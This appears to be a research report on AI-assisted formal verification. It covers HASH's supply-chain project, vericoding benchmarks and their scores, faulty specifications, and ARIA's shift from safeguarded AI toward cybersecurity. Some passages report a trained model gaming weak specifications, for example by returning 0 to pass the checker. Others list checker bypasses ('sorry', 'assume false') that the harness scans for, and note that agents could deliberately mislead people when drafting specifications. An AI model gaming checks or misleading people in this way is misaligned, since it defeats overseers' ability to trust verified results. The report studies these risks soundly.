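The supply-chain project is called SAILS, for "Safeguarded AI for Logistics & Supply-chains". HASH, the company that makes the Petri-net editor Petrinaut, leads it with Oxford's computer science department, according to HASH's *Safeguarded AI for Supply Chains* (2025). The project focuses on biopharmaceuticals, where products are often fragile and a late delivery can harm a patient.

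The team started by asking people how their supply chains worked. *AI Adoption in Biopharmaceutical Supply Chains* (Pickering, 2025) reported early findings from more than 35 people. By the end of the year, the team had held over 100 interviews with more than 80 professionals at more than 40 companies (HASH, *Towards Self-healing Supply Chains*). It also built a library of supply-chain processes, worked with Oxford and other ARIA teams to turn them into mathematical models, and generated synthetic data to run the models on.

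The interviews suggest that the models will be hard to get right. Planners keep much of their reasoning in their heads and use spreadsheets to connect rigid company systems. They routinely adjust forecasts by hand, for instance because the pandemic distorted the historical data or a new tariff is not in the system yet. In an interview for ARIA's *HASH* (2026), the company's chief executive, Dei Vilkinsons, said that a process that seems to have 10 steps may have 50, with 20 branches. Its technology chief, Ciaran Morinan, said that colleagues could take a while to notice that they meant completely different things by "model" or "specification".

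People who used AI complained when they could not trace how a system had reached a recommendation. They often repeated the analysis themselves, so the AI saved them no work even if it was rarely wrong. A proof certificate could remove some of that checking, but only for users who already accepted the model of the real system that the proof relied on.

HASH describes six possible uses, from planning factories ten years ahead to responding to sudden shortages. One is a system that predicts when a refrigerated shipment will leave its permitted temperature range, such as 2 to 8°C, and reroutes or pauses it in time. The world model would contain the expected conditions at each stage of the journey, the possible interventions, and how quickly the product degrades. HASH cites estimates that Europe loses €4 billion a year in wasted vaccines and that the global industry loses more than $35 billion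 to temperature failures, and the ARIA SgAI Notebook repeats them to argue for work on supply chains. These figures are for total losses, not the part that better decisions could prevent.

The safety requirements are still far from formal specifications. The shipment system must "always correctly detect and respond to temperature excursions", which no proof can guarantee if a sensor breaks. It must also never recommend an action that raises the risk of an excursion, so the specification has to state which alternative the action is compared with. Waiting at a depot may be riskier or safer than driving on through the heat, depending on the forecast. A usable version would limit the probability of failure, relative to a stated alternative and a stated model of the sensors.

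The requirements for long-range planning contain a more basic error. The first requirement is that there should be no serious shortfall in supply. The second, as written, is that "Significant investment is made in increasing supply which is not required." HASH obviously meant the opposite, but a program that translated the sentence literally would produce a valid specification that required a company to spend money unnecessarily.

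HASH expects companies to reach safeguarded AI in stages. They would combine their data, write down how they make decisions, then add monitoring, predictions, recommendations and finally automatic action. HASH argues that each early stage is useful on its own. This seems right, and it means much of the near-term benefit would come from ordinary modelling and data work. Certificates would be needed mainly once an AI system starts to recommend or take actions.

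The company planned pilots with multinational firms for 2026, and in June Morinan spoke of "the pilots we're running". Neither the report nor the interview gives results from one. Most of the other models in this field have not faced a real system either:

| Model | Check against reality | Reuse by others |
|---|---|---|
| Chip designs (Giacobbe and colleagues, 2024) | Little needed, since the model is the design itself; manufacturing faults lie outside it | Code is public |
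| Gamblers and random walks (Abate, Giacobbe and Roy) | None; they are mathematical test problems, and the gambler's ruin is a textbook classic | The paper gives the equations |
| Slippery maze (Abate, Contro and colleagues) | None; PRISM confirmed the probabilities within the model | Code is public |
| Building and water tanks (Giacobbe and colleagues, 2026) | None; the faults were simulated | Adapted from the published PRoTECT benchmarks |
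| Medicine supply chains (HASH) | Interviews with experts and synthetic data | HASH's platform is free to pilot partners |

The models that outsiders can most easily reuse are mostly those least related to industry. This may be hard to change. HASH notes that synthetic data is good enough for a prototype, but that showing a system meets a company's needs requires the company's own data. Many of the companies restrict what leaves their networks, and their suppliers may refuse to share anything. Even if a pilot succeeds, other researchers could therefore be able to check the certificate but not the model it relies on.

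## AI tools that write specifications and proofs, 2025–2026

The plan for guaranteed safe AI gave most of the formal work to AI, and by 2025 general-purpose language models could do some of it. The work divides into three tasks. For the absolute-value program they would look like this:

- Autoformalization turns informal text, code or intent into a formal statement. A model might start with "return the absolute value of x" and produce *r ≥ 0, and either r = x or r = −x*.
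- Proving starts with a formal statement, such as that a given program meets this specification, and produces a proof of it.
- Vericoding starts with the specification alone and produces both a program and a proof that the program meets it.

A proof checker can verify whether a model has succeeded at proving or vericoding, but not at autoformalization, because a correct formalization must match what the user wanted.

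### Propose, check and revise

Most of these tools put a language model in a loop with a proof checker. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, describe a typical loop. One of their tasks is to add two binary numbers, written as lists of 0s and 1s with the lowest digit first, so that 1, 0, 1 is five and 1, 1 is three. The specification is:

*if a and b contain only 0s and 1s, then so does add(a, b), and value(add(a, b)) = value(a) + value(b).*

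The loop then runs as follows:

1. A script gives the model a file that contains the specification, with gaps for the program, the proof and any helper lemmas.
2. The model fills the gaps.
3. The script searches the model's text for known ways round the checker. In Lean, for instance, the word *sorry* stands in for a missing proof, and in Dafny *assume false* makes every later statement provable.
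4. The script inserts the text into the original file, so the model cannot change the specification, and runs the checker.
5. If the checker rejects the file, perhaps because the proof omits the case where two 1s produce a carry, the script sends the error messages to the model, which tries again.

The model can change both the program and the proof between attempts, so it can look for a program that is easier to verify. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (Yao, 2026) prints a response to an addition task in which Claude Opus 4.7 proposed converting both inputs to ordinary numbers, adding them and converting the answer back. The specification permits this because Lean's ordinary numbers can be any size. Cryptographers would have little use for the program, because they write such routines to handle numbers too large for a processor to work with directly.

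### The vericoding benchmark

Bursuc and 12 co-authors, including Max Tegmark, came from the Beneficial AI Foundation and MIT. They coined "vericoding" to contrast with "vibe coding", in which a programmer describes what they want in ordinary language and accepts whatever code the model writes.

"A benchmark for vericoding: formally verified program synthesis" presents 12,504 specifications, with 3,029 in Dafny, 2,334 in Verus and 7,141 in Lean. They came from collections of ordinary programming exercises, the documentation of numerical libraries, and earlier verification benchmarks, including VERINA and CLEVER. The researchers deleted any existing programs and proofs. Where a source had only an informal description, a language model wrote the formal specification. Models also translated specifications between the three languages, and a further model judged the translations. About half of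 the specifications, 6,174, were new or newly translated.

After checks on compilation, formatting and quality, 10,868 tasks remained. The team scored 4,006 of these separately because their specifications were weaker and allowed more trivial solutions. These all came from FVAPPS, a Lean benchmark that two researchers had made from Python exercises. The headline results cover the rest:

| Language | Tasks | Best single model | Solved by at least one of nine models |
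|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 2,334 | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 82.2% |
| Verus | 2,166 | 30.9% (GPT-5) | 44.3% |
| Lean | 2,361 | 17.9% (GPT-5) | 26.8% |

A solution counted if it passed both the search for cheating and the checker. Each model had five attempts per task, or ten on the big-number tasks. The well-known figures of 82%, 44% and 27% therefore allow at least 45 attempts per task across nine models, and someone using only one model would have solved noticeably fewer tasks.

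The Lean figure also depends a lot on the mix of tasks. A quarter of the tasks used a new Lean feature for reasoning about programs, and the nine models together solved only 7.6% of those. Without those tasks, the Lean figure would be about 33%. Including FVAPPS, where the models solved 41.8% of tasks, would instead bring it to about 36%.

Bursuc and colleagues found that the models wrote programs easily but mostly failed on the proofs. Proofs are easier in Dafny because its solver finds many routine steps and its whole numbers have no size limit. A Verus proof has to rule out overflow, the flaw in the absolute-value program on a 32-bit computer. The models' Lean training data was probably mostly mathematics, not programs. Poor translations could explain part of the gap between the languages, but Dafny was also the easiest in *AlgoVeri* (2026), a benchmark with matching specifications in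 all three.

The team also tested proving by itself, on 782 existing Dafny programs. The best score rose from 68% in June 2024 to 89% for a single model in 2025. (The paper's summary gives the rise as 68% to 96%, but the 96% combines several models.)

### Scores since 2025

Yao's MIT thesis, which Tegmark supervised, revisited 423 of the Lean tasks in May 2026. Yao chose three groups of tasks with relatively good specifications and gave the models three things the original loop lacked: time to reason before answering, a record of their earlier attempts, and a search tool for Lean's library of proved mathematics.

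| Model and method | Share of the 423 tasks solved |
|---|---|
| GPT-5, original loop | 22.5% |
| GPT-5.4, original loop with reasoning off | 24.6% |
| GPT-5.4, new method, 10 calls to the model | 60.3% |
| GPT-5.4, new method, 50 calls | 95.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, new method, 50 calls | 57.0% |

The same model went from 24.6% to 95.0%, so most of the gain came from the method, and GPT-5.4 is unlikely to have memorised published solutions. With ten calls per task, the run cost about $65 at list prices, or 15 cents a task, assuming ideal reuse of earlier text. At the rate of the seL4 verification, a person would take about a day to verify one or two lines of code.

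On the 62 big-number tasks, GPT-5.4 solved 20 in the first 20 calls and another 22 in the next ten. Yao suspects that the model tends to stick with its first strategy and does better after dropping it. A search procedure that tried several strategies in parallel was meant to fix this, but the first version solved only 67.8% of the 423 tasks in 50 calls. A later version used fewer tokens on tasks of medium difficulty but still did worse than the simple loop on the hardest ones.

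Scores on VERINA, which has 189 Lean tasks, are harder to compare because different groups have used it to test different things. Ye (2026), in *VERINA*, reported that the best model in the original tests, OpenAI's o3, wrote correct code for 72.6% of the tasks, adequate specifications for 52.3% and valid proofs for 4.9%, with one try at each. In December 2025 the company Harmonic announced on a Lean forum that its system Aristotle had settled 96.8% of the tasks (Shanker, 2025, *Aristotle achieves SOTA 96.8% proof generation on VERINA*). Aristotle had only to prove or disprove that the benchmark's own programs met their specifications, and did not have to write the programs. Logical Intelligence's *Aleph Reaches State‑of‑the‑Art* reports that the company's system, Aleph, scored 100% and that the VERINA team confirmed the score.

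GPT-5.4 solved 96.3% of the VERINA tasks in Yao's experiment when it also had to write the program. Smaller budgets give lower scores. In August 2026, *P³* reported that Gemini 3 Pro scored 60.8% when it wrote the program before the proof and 72.0% when it planned them together, under the same time and cost limits.

CLEVER sets a longer task because the model must first write its own specification from an English description. The best system in the original tests completed one of the 161 problems. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) raised this to 59 with general coding agents, and most of the remaining failures came from faults in the benchmark. For FVAPPS, Dougherty and Mehta reported in *Proving the Coding Interview* that Claude Sonnet proved 30% of a sample of 406 theorems and Gemini proved 18%. GPT-5 later solved 38.0% of FVAPPS in the vericoding tests, though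 these counted a task only if the model completed all of it.

#### From functions to whole projects

Nearly all of these tasks concern one function, with a solution under about 100 lines. Real verified software has many parts whose proofs depend on one another, which is why one new seL4 feature had cost a person-year. Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Vero*, built a benchmark of 43 projects in Lean, with 743 functions to write and 2,705 specifications to prove. A project counts as solved only if the agent proves every specification. One of them, from a small banking example, is:

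*if account n does not exist, then after somebody creates it, its balance is 0.*

(By itself this would allow a program that emptied everybody else's account at the same time, so a bank needs other specifications too.)

The best agent solved 27 of the 43 projects, and ten remained unsolved by any agent. Ye and colleagues found that agents tended to work on specifications one at a time, although the hard projects needed lemmas that several proofs could share. Agents also rewrote a function to make one proof easier and broke other proofs. Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, reported weak early results on another benchmark of similar size, drawn from a cryptographic library that the messaging app Signal uses. By mid-2026, AI had therefore largely mastered small verified functions, but not small verified projects with a fixed design.

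### Research mathematics

AI tools have made the most progress on proofs in mathematics. Sophie Huiberts, who works on optimization, reported in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (November 2026) that OpenAI had released an AI-generated disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture. The conjecture held that a fairly short path along the edges always connects any two corners of a polyhedron (a flat-faced solid in any number of dimensions). The proof checker Lean accepted the disproof.

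A few days later Anthropic posted a solution by Claude to the invariant subspace problem, which had been open for decades. The blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras describes it in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (December 2026). The problem concerns Hilbert spaces, which extend ordinary geometry to any number of dimensions, including infinitely many. Claude's result, which proof checkers have also accepted, is in words:

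*there is a bounded linear operator T on a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space such that the only closed subspaces that T maps into themselves are the zero subspace and the whole space.*

If somebody had left out "infinite-dimensional" when formalizing this, the statement would be trivially true, because a one-dimensional space has no subspaces except zero and the whole space. A model could prove it in a line or two, and the checker would rightly accept the proof. This risk is small for a famous problem, since the statement fits in a sentence and thousands of mathematicians know what it should be.

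The risk is greater for results that few people will read closely. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with some Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, argues that AI-written Lean code is good evidence only once it has passed certain further tests, which nobody had yet run systematically on OpenAI's papers. It also notes that Lean itself had turned out to have a soundness bug, which can let a checker accept an invalid proof. But the three papers that their authors had withdrawn by then, because of a sign error, had no Lean code.

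*Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) explains how any mathematician who subscribes to a leading AI model can verify their own papers. In his introduction to the post, Kevin Buzzard doubted that he would have believed this in 2024.

### Who built the tools

AI companies built nearly all of the systems that find proofs. Harmonic and Logical Intelligence specialise in formal reasoning, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have general models that do it well. The companies have also started proving properties of real software. *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's agents wrote over three million lines of proof about Signal's core cryptography. According to *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026), Anthropic and the company Theorem used Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source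 libraries.

The safety programmes contributed mainly benchmarks and experiments. Tegmark's group at MIT, which included Yao and Tan, made the vericoding benchmark with the Beneficial AI Foundation. University researchers without an obvious link to the safety programmes produced CLEVER and Vero, and Berkeley and Meta produced VERINA. ARIA cancelled its machine-learning track, which was meant to develop AI that searches for proofs.

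It matters little to the safety programmes that companies built the provers, because a programme can rent a company's prover without trusting the company. It is unclear whether the programmes' benchmarks sped up the companies' work. The companies probably had enough commercial reasons to do it anyway.

### A specification for sorting

When a proof takes a model a few minutes, the person who writes the specification is doing most of the work that still needs care. Sorting a list of numbers is about as simple a job as programmers ever specify, and the obvious specification is wrong:

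*for all positions i < j in the output: out[i] ≤ out[j].*

A specification for a sorting program might require only that the output be in order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies it, because an empty list has no two positions to compare. If the specification also requires the output to be as long as the input, the program can still return a list of zeros. Requiring the same values to appear in both lists rules out the zeros, but the program can still replace a duplicate of one value with a duplicate of another.

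Take the input 2, 1, 2, for which the right answer is 1, 2, 2. All four specifications below accept the right answer, but they differ on wrong ones:

| The output must be | Empty list | 2, 1, 2 | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| in order | accepts | rejects | accepts | accepts |
| in order and as long as the input | rejects | rejects | accepts | accepts |
| in order, as long as the input, with the same values present | rejects | rejects | rejects | accepts |
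| in order, with every value as often as in the input | rejects | rejects | rejects | rejects |

The last row is the repair. Formally, it adds this to the original condition:

*for every value v: count(v, out) = count(v, in).*

For a list of numbers, only the correctly sorted list now meets the specification. When people are sorted by surname, the repaired specification still allows two people called Smith to come out in either order, so it is too weak for users who need them to stay in their original order.

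A specification can also be too strict. If the author requires *out[i] < out[j]*, no output for the input 2, 1, 2 can be in order and keep both 2s, so no program can meet the specification and a prover will search forever. A contradictory assumption about the input does more harm, because every program then meets the specification.

### How often specifications are wrong

Tan trained a small open model on Dafny tasks from the vericoding benchmark, rewarding it for passing the checker. Its average score on unseen tasks rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, including some credit for programs that compiled but did not verify. Some of the model's solutions were very short. The specification for a task about packing cowbells required only a result of zero or more, and the model learned to return 0. In another task, the specification contained a formula for the area of a farm, and the model's program called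 that formula. This second program is correct, so the shortcut matters only if the goal is to teach the model to program.

Tan then had Claude Opus 4.5 grade all 2,334 Dafny tasks in the benchmark. By its grading, only 1,149 were faithful to their descriptions, did not give away the answer and were not too easy. On the filtered tasks, with a training method that gave the model being trained the checker's errors and let it try again, the share solved rose from 9.7% to 31.1%.

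Other groups have measured related problems:

| Material examined | Problems found |
|---|---|
| Sample of successful vericoding solutions (Bursuc and colleagues) | About 9% of specifications too weak, another 15% badly translated |
| VERINA's own programs and specifications (Harmonic) | 23 of 189 did not match |
| CLEVER's reference specifications (Sosso and colleagues) | 80 of 161 arguably wrong |
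| Python exercises that a model solved through Dafny (Vempaty and colleagues) | 94.7% of accepted programs had no postcondition |
| Rust programs with verified specifications (Vempaty and colleagues) | 11.5% and 14.8% failed hidden tests, on two benchmarks |

The 23 mismatches are the tasks that Aristotle disproved, according to Harmonic's *Aristotle Learns to Code*. A mismatch can come from an error in the program rather than the specification. The CLEVER figure is the most striking because people had written those specifications carefully. The CLEVER team reviewed and accepted all 80 findings. An earlier method that tried random inputs had flagged only 18.

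In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) reproduced another group's method with Claude Opus 4.7, and Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs. But the example in that group's prompt had no postcondition, the part of a Dafny specification that describes the result, so the model rarely wrote one. Dafny had still proved useful things, such as that the programs stop, but for the great majority it had proved nothing about whether the answers were right.

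These rates come from benchmarks, several of which relied on machine translation, so they are weak evidence of how often an engineer would get a specification wrong. They do show that experts and careful review miss many errors. The need for expert labour is another limit. Tan mentions the Liquid Tensor Experiment, a well-known pure mathematics project in which a team of specialists took a month to translate one theorem's statement into Lean.

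Models can write plausible specifications, but it is hard to know which ones are right. In Sosso and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 4.6 produced a defensible specification for 98.8% of CLEVER's problems, although it was largely the agents themselves that judged what was defensible. Success rates are also much lower than in vericoding when a model has to write the specification, the program and the proof. Vempaty and colleagues' system managed all three in 7.8% of its attempts at a set of Rust problems, and the best earlier result was 5.5%. Some of the gap with vericoding arises because Rust is harder than Dafny.

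### Checking a specification against intent

Shuvendu Lahiri of Microsoft Research calls this problem "intent formalization". (Lahiri keeps "autoformalization" for translating a text that is already complete, whereas a user's request usually leaves things out.) There is no final authority on a specification except the user, so Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, proposes measuring its quality with examples of correct inputs and outputs:

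- The specification is *sound* on the examples if it accepts all of them.
- Its *completeness* is the share of wrong outputs that it rejects, after a program has altered the correct ones.

The sorting table is a test of this kind. All four specifications are sound on the one example, and their completeness is 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%. Such a test can mislead, because the third specification would also have scored 100% if 1, 1, 2 had not been among the wrong outputs.

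Nobody needs a program to run this test, so it can catch a mistake before any proving starts. Lahiri gives an example in which GPT-4 had specified a function that finds the elements two lists have in common:

*if x is in the result, then x is in both lists; and the result has no duplicates.*

Expert reviewers had rated this specification "strong", but an empty result always satisfies it. Changing "if" to "if and only if" fixes the error. The automated test found this error and several others that human reviewers had missed. Running a specification on examples is difficult when it contains phrases like "for every number", because a computer cannot check every number one at a time. Lahiri's group developed symbolic methods for some of these cases.

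Vempaty and colleagues propose an even faster check for Dafny, which takes under a hundredth of a second. It rejects a program unless its postcondition refers to something defined in a separate specification file. When they first tried it on their own system, about 27% of the verified components failed. The check is crude because it rejects a good postcondition that the model wrote out in full and accepts one that refers to a definition that is always true. They recommend reporting the result of a similar check, or of a test on wrong outputs, alongside any verification rate.

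#### Proving that a specification is wrong

Provers can also help find errors. Vero lets an agent submit a proof that no program can meet a specification, or that the benchmark's own program is wrong. While Ye and colleagues were building the benchmark, such proofs exposed several mistakes that human reviewers had missed. A refutation is as trustworthy as any other checked proof, so this is one of the better uses of automated proving. This method would find the sorting specification that no program can meet, but not the one that accepts an empty list, because that specification contains no contradiction.

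In CLEVER, a model writes a specification from an English description, then has to prove that it is equivalent to a hidden reference specification. Agreement is good evidence that the specification is right, because two independent authors are unlikely to make the same slip, although two specifications that no program can meet also count as equivalent. Disagreement is much less informative. Sosso and colleagues found many pairs that differed only because the English allowed two readings. Clearer guidance raised the number of defensible specifications that Claude wrote from 147 to 157, but the number that matched the reference fell from 59 to 56. They then asked Claude to cover every reasonable reading of the 105 problems still without a match, and 15 of the 290 specifications it wrote matched.

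#### Asking the user

Ambiguous requests need clarification from the user. For example, "remove duplicates" from 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 could mean 1, 2, 3, 4 or 1, 3, 4. TiCoder, a tool from Lahiri's group, generates several candidate programs, looks for an input on which they disagree, and shows the user one of the outputs to accept or reject. In a study of 15 professional developers, the share who judged AI-written code correctly rose from 40% to 84% with TiCoder. The study was small and used short exercises, but the method suits people who can't read formal specifications, since users see only examples.

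Another approach is to restrict what a specification can express. 3DGen, also from Microsoft, uses an AI model to translate published descriptions of network formats into a small language designed for specifying them, and a verified compiler turns the result into a parser. It has handled 20 standard formats. The compiler rules out memory errors whatever the model writes, so the remaining risk is that the model mistranslates the description.

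For old software without a good written description, Atlas Computing planned to infer the specification from the code and its tests. Reviewing a draft specification is easier than writing one from scratch, but a specification inferred from a faulty program may treat the fault as required behaviour. Lahiri makes a similar point about Daikon, an older tool that monitors running programs and records properties that always seem to hold. Daikon can't capture any intention that the program's behaviour doesn't already show.

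All of these methods work best when people can recognise a right answer. Lahiri acknowledges that it is unclear what a postcondition would mean for a machine-learning pipeline. For a power grid, a tool like TiCoder could probably find the case where the two versions of ARIA's harm specification give different results, in which a controller prevents 40 dangerous hours and causes 30 others. The tool could show that case to the people affected, but they might not agree on the answer.

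## ARIA's change of course, November 2025 to May 2026

In early 2025 ARIA still planned to fund its own AI systems to help write world models, search for proofs and train controllers. Between November 2025 and May 2026 it cancelled that work, dropped the next round of applications in physical industries, changed the programme's director and published a new thesis. The modelling language and platform, which ARIA had wanted as support for a gatekeeper, became the programme's main product.

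### The machine-learning award

ARIA had set aside £18 million for one non-profit organisation to do the machine-learning work. It funded up to five teams to spend three and a half months writing full proposals. The winner would work in a secure environment and, as ARIA saw it, protect most of its inventions as trade secrets. The work had four objectives:

- helping experts turn documents and data into formal world models
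- reasoning consistently with those models
- verifying that an action or plan is safe
- training controllers with safety guarantees, along with backups for them

Shortly before applications closed, David Dalrymple, then the director, told ARIA's chief technology officer and Nora Ammann, then the programme's technical specialist, that ARIA would more likely than not select none of the teams. The chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple agreed, and the chief executive approved the idea on a call. Dalrymple gave this account in an interview on 28 November, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025).

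Dalrymple's reason was that every frontier model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than expected. Measurements by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI capabilities, showed the same trend over the last four or five models. ARIA now expected general models to acquire many of the necessary skills anyway, which made a dedicated team much less valuable.

This was a good forecast about proofs, as Yao's vericoding results showed the following May. The argument is weaker for training controllers. AI companies have strong commercial reasons to build models that write correct code, but fewer reasons to work out how to train a small, verifiable controller for an electricity grid. The argument is also doubtful for world models. HASH, the maker of Petrinaut, noted that ARIA had stepped back from AI for world modelling, and said it would keep investing in that area because the question still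 mattered.

The cancellation also reversed ARIA's plan to keep the machine-learning methods secret for fear of misuse. Dalrymple now hoped that AI companies would use ARIA's open-source tools and examples to train their next models. A proof checker gives a training signal that is harder to cheat than a set of tests, because a proof has to cover every case. Cheating is still possible, as Tan's small model showed by exploiting weak specifications. Models trained this way may also get better at finding security holes, which is the sort of misuse ARIA had feared.

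### From physical systems to cybersecurity

Early in 2026 ARIA announced that it would not go ahead with the second phase of applications in physical systems such as grids and supply chains. Existing projects could run to their scheduled end, and ARIA considered extending a few of them. New work would focus on cybersecurity.

The physical applications had been meant to demonstrate a safer way of deploying AI, in which a developer would release only narrow outputs with quantitative guarantees instead of giving the public a general chat model. This made sense if developers might keep their most dangerous models off the open market. ARIA said that rapid progress had falsified "the hypothesis that high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available" (dual-use AI can do harm as well as good). Once anyone can get such a model, some people will be able to use it without these safeguards, and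 everyone else will need defences against them.

Dalrymple also wanted results sooner, because AI seemed likely to change society sooner. Feedback comes faster in information technology than in physical industries. The leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect connections between two points on the internet. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control once used dedicated wires for such connections, but many now use the internet, where attackers can reach them.

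The precedent for the move to cybersecurity was HACMS, a DARPA programme that Kathleen Fisher had led. Fisher was about to become ARIA's chief executive, and her background may have made the move easier, but ARIA cancelled the machine-learning award while her predecessor was still in charge. It has since funded eight cybersecurity projects.

### The change of director

By the end of April 2026, after almost three years as director, Dalrymple had handed the programme to Ammann and become its technical adviser. ARIA normally appoints directors for three years and can extend the term by two. In *Term-limited by design* (2026), ARIA presented the handover as an example of that system.

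Dalrymple began the change of course, and Ammann had helped to run the programme since before its launch and took part in the conversation that ended the machine-learning award. The change therefore does not look like a new director overturning a predecessor's plan.

### The two theses

ARIA published Ammann's thesis in May 2026. It differs from Dalrymple's in these ways:

| | First thesis (2024) | Second thesis (2026) |
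|---|---|---|
| Problem | Powerful AI could cause a catastrophe, and testing cannot rule this out | AI writes software faster than anyone can verify it |
| Main aim | Show that a gatekeeper can safeguard many valuable uses of AI | Make formal modelling and verification faster, larger in scale and wider in scope |
| Language and platform | "Scaffolding" for the gatekeeper | An open-source toolkit with which "fleets of AI agents" produce verified work |
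| Machine learning | One secure institution adapts frontier models | No separate track; general models do the work |
| Demonstration | An AI controller or decision-support tool in at least one physical industry | Verified software first, then hardware and physical systems |
| Value of an application | Billions of pounds in total | Hundreds of millions of pounds a year |
| How it reduces the risk from AI | Developers agree to use powerful AI only inside verified systems | Society becomes harder to attack or disrupt |
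| After the programme | Others follow the same path to safe, transformative AI | Others use the toolkit to build the most important applications |

The figures for value are closer than they look, since £200 million a year for 20 years is £4 billion. Much of the technical content is also the same. ARIA still wants a language that covers known and unknown odds, and specifications that limit harm relative to doing nothing. It still describes a main controller with a monitor and a backup controller, but now as one possible application among many. ARIA uses the word "gatekeeper" only where it explains what has changed.

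ARIA has also kept a weaker version of the plan to persuade developers. It hopes that working examples will change what engineers, governments and AI safety researchers believe is achievable.

ARIA's funding moved in the same direction. Its original calls offered about £23 million in total for theory, the platform, interfaces and social science, and the £18 million from machine learning would raise that to £41 million. ARIA is also spending £22 million on the cybersecurity projects, and it offered £5.4 million for the first applications. These figures add up to £68.4 million, but ARIA still describes Safeguarded AI as a £59 million programme, so it probably awarded less than it offered in some of the calls.

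### Whether this was a retreat

The case for the change is that ARIA would otherwise have spent 30% of its budget on skills it could soon rent from AI companies. It stopped before awarding the money. The language and platform were also among the three demonstrations that ARIA had originally said would each justify the programme, and a verified firewall is useful whoever controls the most powerful AI.

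The case against the change starts with the programme's original aim. In its first thesis, ARIA wanted to convince the world that AI with guarantees could make humanity safe from rogue AI in less than 15 years and deliver more than 5% of the value of unrestricted AI in the meantime. Developers might then agree to wait. Faster AI progress makes such an agreement harder to reach but the danger more urgent. Verified software does not require AI developers to do anything differently. A bug-free firewall keeps out intruders who rely on bugs, but it does not protect against an AI system that an employee has already connected to the network.

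ARIA's evidence for the two main changes is also uneven. It cited METR's measurements when it cancelled the machine-learning award, but in the second thesis it states, without citing evidence, that "timely international consensus on a gatekeeper workflow has become less likely". That may well be true, but in November 2025 ARIA had said its conviction in the programme's vision was unchanged, and this consensus was a large part of the vision.

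Another difficulty is that the second thesis leaves open whether ARIA should assume that frontier models will remain "reasonably steerable through 2030". The original plan was meant to work even if nobody could trust the AI. A proof checker still provides this protection for proofs, but the agents will also help to draft models and specifications, where an agent could deliberately mislead people without breaking any rule of logic.

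Cancelling the machine-learning award therefore looks right, at least for proof search. The claim that the programme has kept its original safety aim is less convincing. Most of its new work would protect society against attackers who use AI, or let people check what AI has written. That is valuable, but it would not establish that a very powerful AI system is safe to run. Among the cybersecurity projects, the work on containing AI agents is closest to the original aim.

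### The platform

ARIA invited proposals for the platform and its interfaces in February 2025. It offered £14.2 million to between three and six teams, and would decide after 12 months whether each should continue. It then expected people to build models with AI assistants, much as programmers already used AI in their code editors. By May 2026 it expected agents to do most of the building, with people directing and auditing them.

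ARIA thinks existing proof software suits this badly because its designers had human users in mind. It set out five requirements for a replacement:

- The platform stores a model as objects and links, such as a battery connected to a wind farm, instead of as text that software has to interpret again each time.
- Agents can try alternatives on separate branches, go back, and merge their results. The platform keeps the dead ends as well as the successes.
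- The database can refuse a change unless a valid proof comes with it.
- The checker examines only what a change affects, and many checks can run at once.
- Each agent works on its own copy of the data, and the copies synchronise later, so that agents do not have to wait for one another.

ARIA called these its "current thinking", so in May 2026 they described software that teams still had to build.

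#### One agent's change

Suppose the database contains the wind farm and battery from the earlier example, with the proof that they supply the grid smoothly because the wind farm's limit of 5 megawatts a minute is within the battery's limit of 6. An agent has the task of adding turbines. On ARIA's plan, with invented figures, the work would go like this:

1. The agent makes a local copy and opens a branch, so its changes do not affect anyone else yet.
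2. It adds the turbines and queries the database for everything that depends on the wind farm's limit. The database follows the links and returns the connection to the battery. A search through text would have returned every 5 in the model.
3. The agent tries to show that the larger wind farm still keeps to the limit of 5. The platform rejects the attempt and returns a counterexample, a gust that changes the output by 5.4 megawatts in a minute. It stores the counterexample for later attempts.
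4. The agent raises the limit to 5.5 and finds a proof.
5. The checker examines that proof and the connection to the battery, where 5.5 is still below 6. It does not recheck the proof about the battery itself. The database accepts the change.
6. Meanwhile, another agent has replaced the battery on its own copy with a cheaper one that can smooth changes of up to 5.2. The wind farm's limit on that copy is still 5, so the database accepts this change too.
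7. The copies synchronise, and the platform tries to merge the two branches. The combined system would need 5.5 to be no more than 5.2, so the platform refuses the merge and reports that condition.
8. A person, or an agent with permission, decides whether to keep the old battery or restrict the turbines. The history records both branches and the decision.

Ordinary version control would probably have merged the branches without reporting a conflict, because the agents had edited different lines of text. The example also shows a tension between two of ARIA's requirements. Both agents had valid proofs, but each proof covered only one copy, so a merged model needs checking again. The more independently the agents work, the more conflicts are likely to appear then.

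Checking only what has changed could save a lot of time. A system of 1,000 components with three connections each would have 1,000 component proofs and 1,500 connections to check. After one component changes, the checker has to examine only one proof and three connections. At one second per check, that takes 4 seconds instead of about 42 minutes. The saving would be much smaller for tightly interlinked software such as seL4.

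#### What the platform would have to trust

ARIA promises that any theorem in the database will be true, as long as the proof checker and its axioms are sound. That condition is harder to meet than it was for a single proof assistant. ARIA's 2025 call listed six existing kinds of proof or certificate that the platform should handle, including Lean proofs, output from automatic solvers and neural certificates. Each kind needs its own checking code, and a bug in any of it could let in a false theorem that other agents build on. Code that runs many checks in parallel is another possible source of bugs. The platform's users could reduce the risk by rechecking important results later with a slower and simpler program.

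### Tools for people

As agents take over the proofs, people's main job is to get the specifications and assumptions right. ARIA wants tools for writing them, finding out what the people affected want, and auditing the result. It also wants tools that let a small team follow the work of many agents, and monitors that compare a running system with its model.

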